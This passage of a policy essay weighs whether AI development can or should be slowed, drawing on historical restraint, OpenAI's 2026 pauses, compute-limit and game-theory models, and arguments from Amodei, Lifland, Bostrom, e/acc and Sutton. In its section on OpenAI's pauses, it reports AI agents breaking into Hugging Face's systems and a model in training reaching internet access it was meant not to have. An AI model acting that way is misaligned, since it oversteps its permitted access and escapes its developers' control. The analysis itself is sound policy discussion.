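Meanwhile, France built enough reactors in the 1970s and 1980s to supply most of its electricity, and China is building many now. American restraint did not prevent nuclear power from spreading, but it may have slowed the development of better reactors everywhere. One of China's experimental reactors, which uses molten salt, is based on a design that an American laboratory tested in the 1960s, which suggests that other countries didn't quickly take over the research the United States had dropped.

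**Human germline editing.** A child born from an embryo with edited DNA can pass the changes on to descendants. Editing embryos became much easier after researchers developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012. Many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but some of them, including Britain, allow scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory under licence. The restraint therefore applies mainly to the use of edited embryos in reproduction.

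In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace considers human genetic modification a notable case because countries barely pursue it, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive and they have never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. He Jiankui's experiment shows that a scientist can break the rule against editing embryos, but hardly anyone copied him in the years that followed, so its supporters still largely got what they wanted.

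### Whether AI is too valuable or too easy to hide

One objection is that nobody stood to gain as much from these technologies as companies and states could from AI. This seems right. A country that edited its citizens' genes to make them more intelligent would have to wait twenty years for the benefits, and a company that developed a strep A vaccine would receive only a small part of the vaccine's value to the world. An AI company can start selling a new model a few weeks after training it.

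The difference in value is a good reason to expect that slowing AI would take more effort and work less reliably. It would make slowing AI impossible only if someone always managed to get around the restrictions. Nuclear power is also a problem for this objection, because in 1973 many governments thought it was the future of energy.

Grace also replies that if advanced AI would probably destroy the people who built it, they would have no more reason to build it than to build a machine that does nothing useful. Grace recognises that this argument works only if the builders agree about the danger. A company that thinks the danger is small, or that it will come much later than the profits, still has a strong incentive to continue.

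Another objection is that AI projects are harder for inspectors to find than nuclear reactors. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly continued to develop them for many years, so that case counts as a failure of restraint. But restraint has mostly held in embryo editing, which a scientist can do in a small laboratory. It seems to depend on most people with the necessary skills thinking that editing embryos would be wrong. Most people with the skills to develop AI do not yet think that about developing it.

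Some kinds of AI research are much harder to hide than others. A training run on 100,000 chips needs a huge building and a great deal of electricity, so hiding it would be roughly as hard as hiding a power plant. But a few people with ordinary computers can look for more efficient methods. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to enforce than a limit on the search for better methods. As training costs fall, dangerous systems may need less of the equipment that inspectors can see.

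Finally, the objection that restraint only delays technologies counts only against stopping AI for good. Restraint did only delay recombinant DNA, and perhaps nuclear power. Grace describes a habit of thinking that if we can't hold AI back forever, we can hold it back for "essentially zero time". Nobody would reason this way about medicine, even though it only delays death.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

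Some recent evidence also comes from AI itself, because OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI found signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did next.

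OpenAI first stopped some uses of its most capable models on its research computers, wherever those models could run code or reach the internet. Some of this work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for doing well. The company's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

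Much work continued during these pauses. OpenAI later said that the pause "did not halt all research", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

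The second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access that OpenAI had intended to block. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

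That pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found and blocked access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training restarted 11 days after the pause began. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems appear.

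These events refute the claim that a leading AI company can't stop training its best models. OpenAI stopped twice while competing with other companies, then started again. The pauses affected work inside the company, which reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the slowdown will continue after the pauses because OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra computing power, which the company estimates at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses, though this varies a lot.

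They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can slow AI development as a whole. The two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, although the largest run waited longer. OpenAI may have made up some of the lost time afterwards. We don't know when Astra would have appeared without the delay, but even a month's difference would be too small to affect most claims about what AI will be able to do by 2030.

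OpenAI also had its own reasons for stopping. Its models were breaking out of the environments it had built for them, and a company might pause to fix that just as a factory shuts down to repair a dangerous machine. The two pauses don't show that OpenAI would stop for a year to give society time to adapt, or that its rivals would stop too if it did. But though they were short, they are counterexamples to some people's claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop even for safety reasons.

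### How long a limit on computing power would last

The most direct way to test the claim that AI development as a whole cannot be slowed is to ask what a particular policy would change. Suppose that a new capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and that just before anyone trains it, all the leading states agree to limit training runs to 10²⁵ operations. Developers who obey the limit must then wait until better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of 50.

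If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls by *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The wait ends when *r*ᵗ = 50, which gives

> *t* = ln 50 / ln *r*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result depends heavily on *r*, and nobody knows *r* very precisely. Estimates that Ho and colleagues and MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in December 2025 suggest trying values from 3 to 60. The table gives the delay in years for four of these values, and shows how it would change under two other assumptions.

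| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Everyone obeys and the fall continues | The limit makes each fall take twice as long | Someone secretly uses ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 16 times | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 60 times | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Even at the fastest rate, the limit delays the capability by about a year if everyone obeys it. That refutes the claim that nothing the leading states do could change when the capability arrives. But a year is short, and anyone who supports such a limit because they want decades of delay should find these numbers discouraging.

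The third column matters because the limit might affect how quickly methods improve. Researchers often discover which methods work by trying them in large experiments, and the limit would rule some of these out. They also use the output of large models to train smaller ones, which requires someone to have trained the large ones first. Investors might lose interest too. But if companies couldn't use more computing power, they would have a stronger reason to look for ways to use less. Progress seems more likely to slow down than speed up, but it is hard to say by how much.

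Evasion would shorten the delay. If a company or state secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, it would need to reduce the requirement by a factor of only 5, and the delay would be less than half as long at every rate in the table. The company or state most willing to cheat might also be the first to gain the capability.

The delay would be longer for more advanced capabilities, because without a limit companies would keep increasing the size of their training runs as well as improving their methods. Suppose the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year. After three years, they would use 50 × 4³, or 3,200, times the computing power the limit allows. Methods would improve during those three years with or without the limit, so that improvement doesn't affect the length of the delay. At the four rates, a capability that companies would have reached in three years would arrive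 about 7.3, 4.5, 2.9 or 2.0 years late. Governments could also lower the limit as methods improved, though they would then have to inspect smaller and smaller data centres.

All of these figures are based on the assumptions that improvements continue at a steady rate and that a smaller run can eventually do whatever a larger one can. If some capabilities require very large runs no matter how good the methods are, the limit would block those capabilities for as long as governments enforced it.

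The engineer believes that machines will match office workers by 2040 whatever anyone does. Whether a delay of a few years would prove him wrong depends on when machines would otherwise have reached that point. If the date were 2035, he would still be right after a delay of 3.6 years, but if it were 2039, a delay of only 1.4 years would prove him wrong.

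## Testing the claim that slowing AI costs too much

If a limit on training runs delays a new capability by even a year, that is enough to answer an engineer who says that nothing could delay it. It doesn't answer a defence minister who accepts that her government could shut down its data centres but thinks that her country would lose too much by doing so, or that no government will ever accept the loss. To answer her, we need to know what her country would lose by slowing AI and whether anyone could reduce that loss.

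### Hard and soft constraints

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They then propose two tests. The first has a yes-or-no answer. If a plan conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, nobody can carry it out. The second is a matter of degree. Soft constraints, such as institutions, incentives and habits, make success less likely without ruling it out, so one plan is more feasible than another if it has a better chance of succeeding under them.

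A treaty that limits training runs breaks no law of physics, so anyone who calls it infeasible must mean that soft constraints make it unlikely. It could be unlikely because states won't try to negotiate it, or because they would fail if they tried. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the leading states seriously try, and a 60 per cent chance that they succeed if they do. The chance of a treaty is then only 6 per cent, mainly because the states probably won't try. If we swap the two figures, the chance is still 6 per cent, but the states would probably try and fail. The second case gives a much better reason to call the treaty infeasible.

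Feasibility also changes over time. A government that cannot check compliance with an agreement this year might be able to in three years if it starts work on inspection methods now. Some philosophers think the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false, and it does blur in practice. A shortage of trained inspectors is close to a hard constraint for a government that must act next month, but a minor problem for one that has five years.

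### Which cost, and who would bear it

Anyone who says that slowing AI costs too much should be able to say which cost they mean, who would bear it, what they are comparing it with, and who could change it. People usually mean one of four costs.

| Cost | Who would bear it | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits, such as later cures | People who are ill or poor now, and investors | Governments, by exempting or funding medical systems |
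| Lost position | Whoever slows down while rivals carry on | The rivals, by slowing down too |
| Enforcement | Taxpayers, and companies that have to admit inspectors | Engineers, by finding ways to inspect that reveal fewer secrets |
| Concentration of power | Everyone subject to the body that operates the brake | Legislators, by limiting its powers and allowing appeals |

Lost position differs from the others because it is relative. When one company loses customers to another, its shareholders are worse off, but the public may not be. If every company slows by the same amount, none loses its place. Lost benefits don't cancel out this way, since a patient who needs a new drug still has to wait when every company is late. Joint slowing therefore removes much of the minister's objection but doesn't address the doctor's. It also adds to the other two costs, because somebody has to check that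 everyone complies and somebody has to decide when they may speed up again.

Even people who want the government to have the power to make that decision worry about how it would be used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes American legislation that would include what he calls speed limits. He thinks the government should be able to block dangerous releases and training runs, but wants a well-defined process so that officials don't make arbitrary decisions in secret. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) replies that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still give the government this power because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

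### What a delay would cost

The largest estimates of lost benefits usually come from medicine. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that delaying AI by a year would delay the cures by a year. The delay would then lead to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

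All of these assumptions are open to dispute. Cures need clinical trials and factories as well as ideas, so delaying AI by a year might delay cures by much less than a year. Researchers could also keep using existing models during the delay. But the calculation leaves out poverty and lost wealth, and including them would increase the estimated harm of delay. And if nobody used the extra time to make AI safer, the deaths might not be offset by any reduction in risk.

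Nick Bostrom puts a much higher value on speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence could keep people as healthy as they were at twenty, and that they would then live about 1,400 years on average. Someone who expects to live another 40 years would then gain life expectancy from superintelligence even if it had a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42.

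This figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, so it can't settle whether to wait a year. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, and it would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by roughly 0.7 percentage points. That is three times the earlier figure but far below 97. When Bostrom allows for progress in safety during a delay, a short pause just before full deployment is preferable in many versions of his model.

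The harm from slowing AI also depends on how much delay a policy causes, which can be hard to guess. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both, and of delaying one pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks. The last two columns below combine his estimates with the assumption that a third of deaths are preventable.

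| Policy | Median delay | Lives lost if cures slip by as much | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | 6–8 million | 0.07–0.10 percentage points |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 4 weeks | 1.5 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days | 110,000–160,000 | 0.001–0.002 percentage points |

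Lifland estimates how much the waiting periods would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and how much holding up the pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities. He assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His estimates are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the one for the pretraining run is slightly too low. Even so, he estimates that holding up a run for six weeks, while the company's researchers keep working, delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

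### What checking would cost

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, spends very roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on this work. If inspecting data centres cost ten times as much, it would still cost less than building one of the largest. The comparison assumes that states would let inspectors in and that dangerous systems will keep needing buildings too large to hide.

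Monitoring can also use computing power. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20 per cent for its new monitoring gives some idea of the scale, although a company monitoring its own models is doing a different job from an inspector checking compliance with a treaty.

The money spent on inspections may matter less than the secrets inspectors learn. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access employees have. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Two rival states would be even warier. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code, which would reveal far fewer secrets but also less about what the chips were doing.

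### How competition makes a choice look like a necessity

People who predict that nobody will slow down mostly have in mind that whoever does would lose ground to rivals. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition can prevent a slowdown, and called the mechanism military-economic adaptationism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalls a famous remark that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force us to do anything. He answers that military and economic competition "forces us through".

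When a new technology appears, any group can ignore it. But if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must either adopt it too or gradually lose land, customers or power to that group. Eventually, nearly every group that still matters uses the technology. Every group chose whether to adopt it, but because those that refused lost out to competitors, a later observer may conclude that nobody ever had a choice.

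Japan's rulers, for example, kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, and the country's weapons fell far behind Europe's without doing it much harm. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built railways, modern industry and a conscript army within a few decades. Its leaders argued bitterly about these changes and could have made them differently, but it is hard to imagine Japan staying as it was and remaining independent. Dafoe thinks the scale of analysis matters, because people who study particular decisions see choices, while people who study whole societies over long periods see technology shaping what survives.

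His mechanism supports the minister, but it also shows what would have to change. A British mill owner in 1830 who refused to employ young children had to pay higher wages than his competitors and might have gone out of business. In 1833 Parliament restricted child labour in most textile mills at once, so obeying the law no longer put him at a disadvantage to his domestic competitors, but the law did not restrict mills abroad. Similarly, a national law on AI could protect a careful company from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones.

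Competition also favours whatever gives an advantage, which need not be the largest model. An army, for example, gains nothing from a system that attacks targets its commanders never chose. Selection can also be slow. A state that rejects a useful technology may lose ground over fifty years, but we can infer little from that about what it would lose by waiting two years.

### A game with two players

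Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B, with higher numbers better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and neither side has to be stupid or wicked to end up in it. The minister's prediction that nobody will slow down is correct in this game, even though both states would prefer that both did.

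Now suppose that the states sign an agreement with inspections. A state that races while the other complies has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, and sanctions would then cost it 4. Its expected penalty is 2, so racing alone is now worth 3 instead of 5. The other numbers stay the same, since two states that are both breaking an agreement are unlikely to punish each other for it. If A thinks that B will slow with probability *p*, its choices are worth

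> slowing: 4*p*
>
> racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is greater than two-thirds. With the penalty, slowing is the right choice only for a state that is fairly confident the other will slow too. Without the penalty, it was not the right choice even then.

For an expected penalty of *c*, the threshold is 2/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 or less, even complete trust would not make slowing better than racing. A penalty of 3 lowers the threshold to 50 per cent, and a penalty of 4 to 40 per cent. Better inspections and harsher sanctions can therefore make up for a lack of trust.

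Inspections also help the victim of cheating. If A finds out early that B is racing, A can speed up again before it falls too far behind. Suppose this raises A's payoff from 0 to 1. With the original penalty of 2, A should then slow if B is more than 50 per cent likely to slow too. In this example, an early warning does as much good as raising the penalty from 2 to 3.

### What the numbers leave out

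Real negotiations would involve more than two parties. If four others must all comply, and each decides independently, each must be a little over 90 per cent likely to comply for the chance that all four do to exceed two-thirds. This overstates the difficulty if some of the four have hardly any chips, since the leading states could safely ignore them.

States would also choose between slowing and racing many times. If each state slows for as long as the other does, and races permanently once the other has raced, slowing can be the better policy even without a penalty. With the payoffs in the table, this holds if each state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. It fails if a state expects to win permanently by racing alone for a year, because that state would have no reason to worry about what its rival did afterwards.

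The players in the game start level, but a country that is a year ahead can slow down for several months by itself and still be in front. Lifland thinks this would not be nearly enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

The most important disagreement is about the payoffs. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about the danger of a Chinese lead. He asks how a slight advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering. In effect, he doubts that the payoff for slowing while the other side races is as low as 0. If that payoff were 1.5, a state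 facing the penalty of 2 should slow whenever the chance that the other will slow is more than one-third.

Someone who believes that the winner of the race would lose control of its own AI will value racing alone at far less than 4, and then no penalty is necessary. The doctor may value slowing together at only 1, because patients would die waiting. He would then see no dilemma, since he would prefer both sides racing to both slowing. These people could agree about every move in the game and still recommend opposite policies because they value the outcomes differently.

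### The offers of 2026

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In September, Amodei published his first essay on what he calls "pacing the frontier," which is also the title of a letter the essay links to. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training or technical progress.

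His plan has three steps. Companies let embedded evaluators in, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did, but the later steps depend on other people. The second needs government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, and the third needs a way to verify that everyone complies.

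The offer to China is conditional. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want any slowdown to let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them.

Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. Sam Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the same need in recent weeks. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. That promise matters more than the expressions of support because it gives outsiders a way to check later promises and a company can start keeping it without waiting for others.

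The governments were much less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes a Chinese state newspaper that described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper's suspicion is understandable. In the game, each state gets 4 when both slow down, but a state that has to slow down and also stay behind might value the same agreement at only 1. It would then do better by racing, whatever the other side did. By lengthening America's lead, chip controls may make it safer for America to slow down, but they also give China less reason to agree to do the same.

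Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. The first two are about what a pause would lose, and the third implies that it would prevent less harm than its supporters think. All three bear on whether a pause would do more good than harm, but none shows that the leading states would fail if they tried to arrange one together.

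Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. This is close to the free-brake question, which Hassabis has already answered. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even then. If so, a treaty with China would not change Amodei's mind, and his critics would do better to argue with him about the benefits and about whether anyone can build AI safely.

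Lifland proposes a different order, in which America would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume, but only as fast as it had to to stay ahead. America would risk part of its lead to find out whether China would agree to slow down. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how long the talks would last, how large the lead is and how quickly companies could restart.

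### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. But the White House did not say when the channel would start working. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

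Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the plans for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries planned to share methods of testing models. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

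The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

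Vaguer reports describe a broader agreement. Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed on precautions for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), which is not a strong source, says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it, which would make it difficult to limit. The disputes over chips remained open. The two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

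None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, so they are not an example of joint slowing. The rule about military decisions restricts what AI may do, and the incident channel lets the two governments pass on warnings. Still, an agreement to slow down would need working communications and some shared idea of how to test a model. Keeping small promises could also give each government a reason to raise its estimate of *p*, though merely announcing them gives very little reason to do so.

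### When a forecast raises the price

The value of *p* depends partly on what people say about AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the belief that AI will inevitably transform society, and traces an important part of it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge argued that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because there was so much to gain. Fisher and Severini warn that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

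The game shows how this could happen. With the penalty in place, a state that thinks its rival is 70 per cent likely to slow down expects 2.8 from slowing and 2.7 from racing, so it slows. Speeches then convince it that nobody can hold AI back, and its estimate falls to 60 per cent. Slowing is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the state races. Its rival has good reason to do the same, and the claim in the speeches comes true even though nothing about chips or inspectors has changed.

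A government's beliefs can also raise the value it places on winning. Suppose it comes to believe that whoever builds the first superintelligence will dominate the world, so that racing alone is worth 8 before the penalty and 6 after it. Racing is then worth 2 + 4*p*, which for any *p* is more than the 4*p* from slowing down. No amount of trust would persuade that government to slow down, and only a larger penalty or valuing winning less could change its choice.

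Fisher and Severini think the belief needs more support than it usually gets. Anyone who holds it has to show that machines can be intelligent in the relevant sense, that the course of history stays fairly constant over the long run, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They can call the result certain only if they are certain of all three. Fisher and Severini think doubting the belief would give governments and companies room to exercise some control.

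This is plausible, but their study analyses arguments and doesn't measure how much beliefs affect spending on AI. Expectations also matter only where inspections and penalties have already made slowing a workable choice. In the original game, which had no penalty, racing was better even for a state that fully trusted its rival, and a government that slowed down because of a hopeful speech would have ended up with nothing.

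### Offering an alternative with a price

Most of what the minister fears comes from human arrangements. States created the rivalry between them and could in principle end it. But a denaturalization argument that stops there doesn't help her, because a country can still lose a war that people could have avoided.

She needs a specific offer, and a critic might propose that all the states with leading AI companies impose a 90-day waiting period, with inspectors in the largest data centres. Based on Lifland's estimate for American policy, this might delay the automation of most office work by about five months, though a worldwide version could have a different effect. If cures were delayed by as long, about eight million more people could die, and governments could try to reduce the deaths by paying for medical AI in the meantime. Any state that found another cheating could resume work within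 a month.

The minister may well reject this plan, but she will have to say what is wrong with it. If she doesn't trust the inspectors, the critic can ask what they would need to see. If she thinks China would refuse because the plan keeps it in second place, they can discuss which chip controls America might lift in return. If she would refuse even with perfect inspections and every rival's agreement, losing position to rivals was never her main objection, and they should discuss the patients instead.

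## Testing the claim that AI's advance is natural and should be accepted

The minister would gladly slow AI development if every rival did the same and nobody lost anything by it. The futurist would still refuse, because he regards machine intelligence as the next step in evolution. To answer him, we need to know what he means by calling AI's advance natural, and why anything natural in that sense should be accepted.

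### Three senses of "natural"

David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that hardly any word is more ambiguous than "nature". He tested three meanings of the word to see whether virtue could be defined as what is natural and vice as what is unnatural. If "natural" means "not miraculous", everything people do is natural, including murder. If it means "usual", heroism is as unnatural as extreme cruelty, because both are rare. If it means "not artificial", good and bad actions are equally unnatural, because people do both on purpose. Hume concluded that in no sense could the word "mark the boundaries of vice and virtue".

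John Stuart Mill's essay *Nature* (1874) gives a similar list of meanings that fits the argument about AI more closely. "Nature" can mean everything that happens, or only what happens without deliberate human action. People also use it to mean what ought to be.

In the first sense, AI's advance is natural because the engineers who train a model obey the laws of physics. Inspectors who switched off the data centre would obey them too, so a ban on AI would be just as natural, and this sense can't help anyone choose between AI and a ban. Mill said that telling people to follow nature in this sense is meaningless because they can't do anything else. He thought they should study nature instead, which can help both sides. For example, knowing how much electricity a training run needs is useful to people who want to build a data centre and to people who want to limit it.

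The second sense of "natural" doesn't fit a technology that thousands of people are paid to build. It is partly true that nobody chose the overall pace of AI development, which results from many separate decisions, as a traffic jam does. The futurist could therefore call the pace natural, but only in the sense that nobody planned it, and nobody thinks it would be wrong to relieve a traffic jam by building a bypass. Mill argued more broadly that all useful action changes the spontaneous course of nature. He added that the crimes for which people are hanged are "nature's every day performances": people starve and drown in nature, but we do not admire anyone who starves or drowns others.

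In the third sense, "AI's advance is natural" means that it ought to happen, which is what the futurist was supposed to prove. Mill thought people often miss this because they assume that whatever is natural in one of the other senses must also be right.

*Natural Goodness* (2001), by the philosopher Philippa Foot, connects nature with goodness more carefully. It argues that we judge living things by how their species lives. A deer that can't run is defective because deer survive by running. The futurist might say that people are a tool-making species, so a society that stopped inventing would be defective too. But this would at most show that people should make tools, not that they should make every tool they can. People also live by raising children and cooperating with neighbours, and if some machine threatened either, the same argument would count against building it.

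### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The account Beff Jezos, which belongs to the physicist Guillaume Verdon, introduced it in a May 2022 tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that capture more of it. They think life began this way, and that physics favours larger and smarter civilisations because these capture energy on a greater scale. They write that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe".

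England's idea is a hypothesis about how matter can become organised, not a law that civilisations must grow. The second law of thermodynamics, which the movement also cites, is well established, but it requires only that the total disorder of an isolated system never decreases. The law also holds on Mars, where, as far as we know, nothing lives.

We also can't use thermodynamics to work out how fast AI should advance. It gives the direction in which a process tends to go, but the speed depends on other things. At room temperature and normal pressure, diamond tends to turn into graphite, but too slowly for anyone to notice. So even if physics favoured smarter civilisations, a fifty-year delay in building advanced AI would be compatible with that tendency.

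The weakest step in the argument is the moral one, that we should help the universe do what it tends to do. If that were right, we should presumably also help it run out of usable energy, which is where the second law seems to lead. We should also burn down libraries rather than lend out their books, because burning releases energy faster. Accelerationists don't recommend either, because they want energy for what intelligent beings can do with it. That is a good reason to want energy, but it is a claim about benefits, and appealing to the will of the universe adds nothing to it. T. H. Huxley, the biologist best known for defending Darwin, made the general point in 1893 when he said that a society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it.

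Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes the movement's manifesto as claiming that the engine of "technocapitalism" "cannot be stopped". An accelerationist can consistently believe that nobody can stop technology permanently and still campaign for it, if they also believe that regulators can delay it.

### Sutton's argument for welcoming succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a more interesting case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI or people augmented by it will take over from humanity as it is now, and that we should feel positive about this. He presented the first part as an argument in four steps leading to a conclusion:

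1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable.

**The prediction ends here and the approval begins.** Sutton marks the change himself. He says that succession could turn out well or badly, asks how we should feel about it, and then encourages people to think positively. His main reasons are:

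6. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and AI is a great success in that effort.
7. From the point of view of the universe, designed intelligence begins a new great stage, after stars, planets and life.
8. So we should be proud of bringing it about.

Patel accepted all four steps of the prediction, but they are less certain than he suggests. States can agree on one limit without sharing a single view about how to run the world. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The fourth step seems right if we compare people with gorillas, but the most intelligent people don't usually hold the most power. Even if every step is true, words like "eventually" and "over time" leave the date open. Sutton's argument would be just as good if succession took a thousand years, so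 it gives no reason to think that slowing AI is impossible this century.

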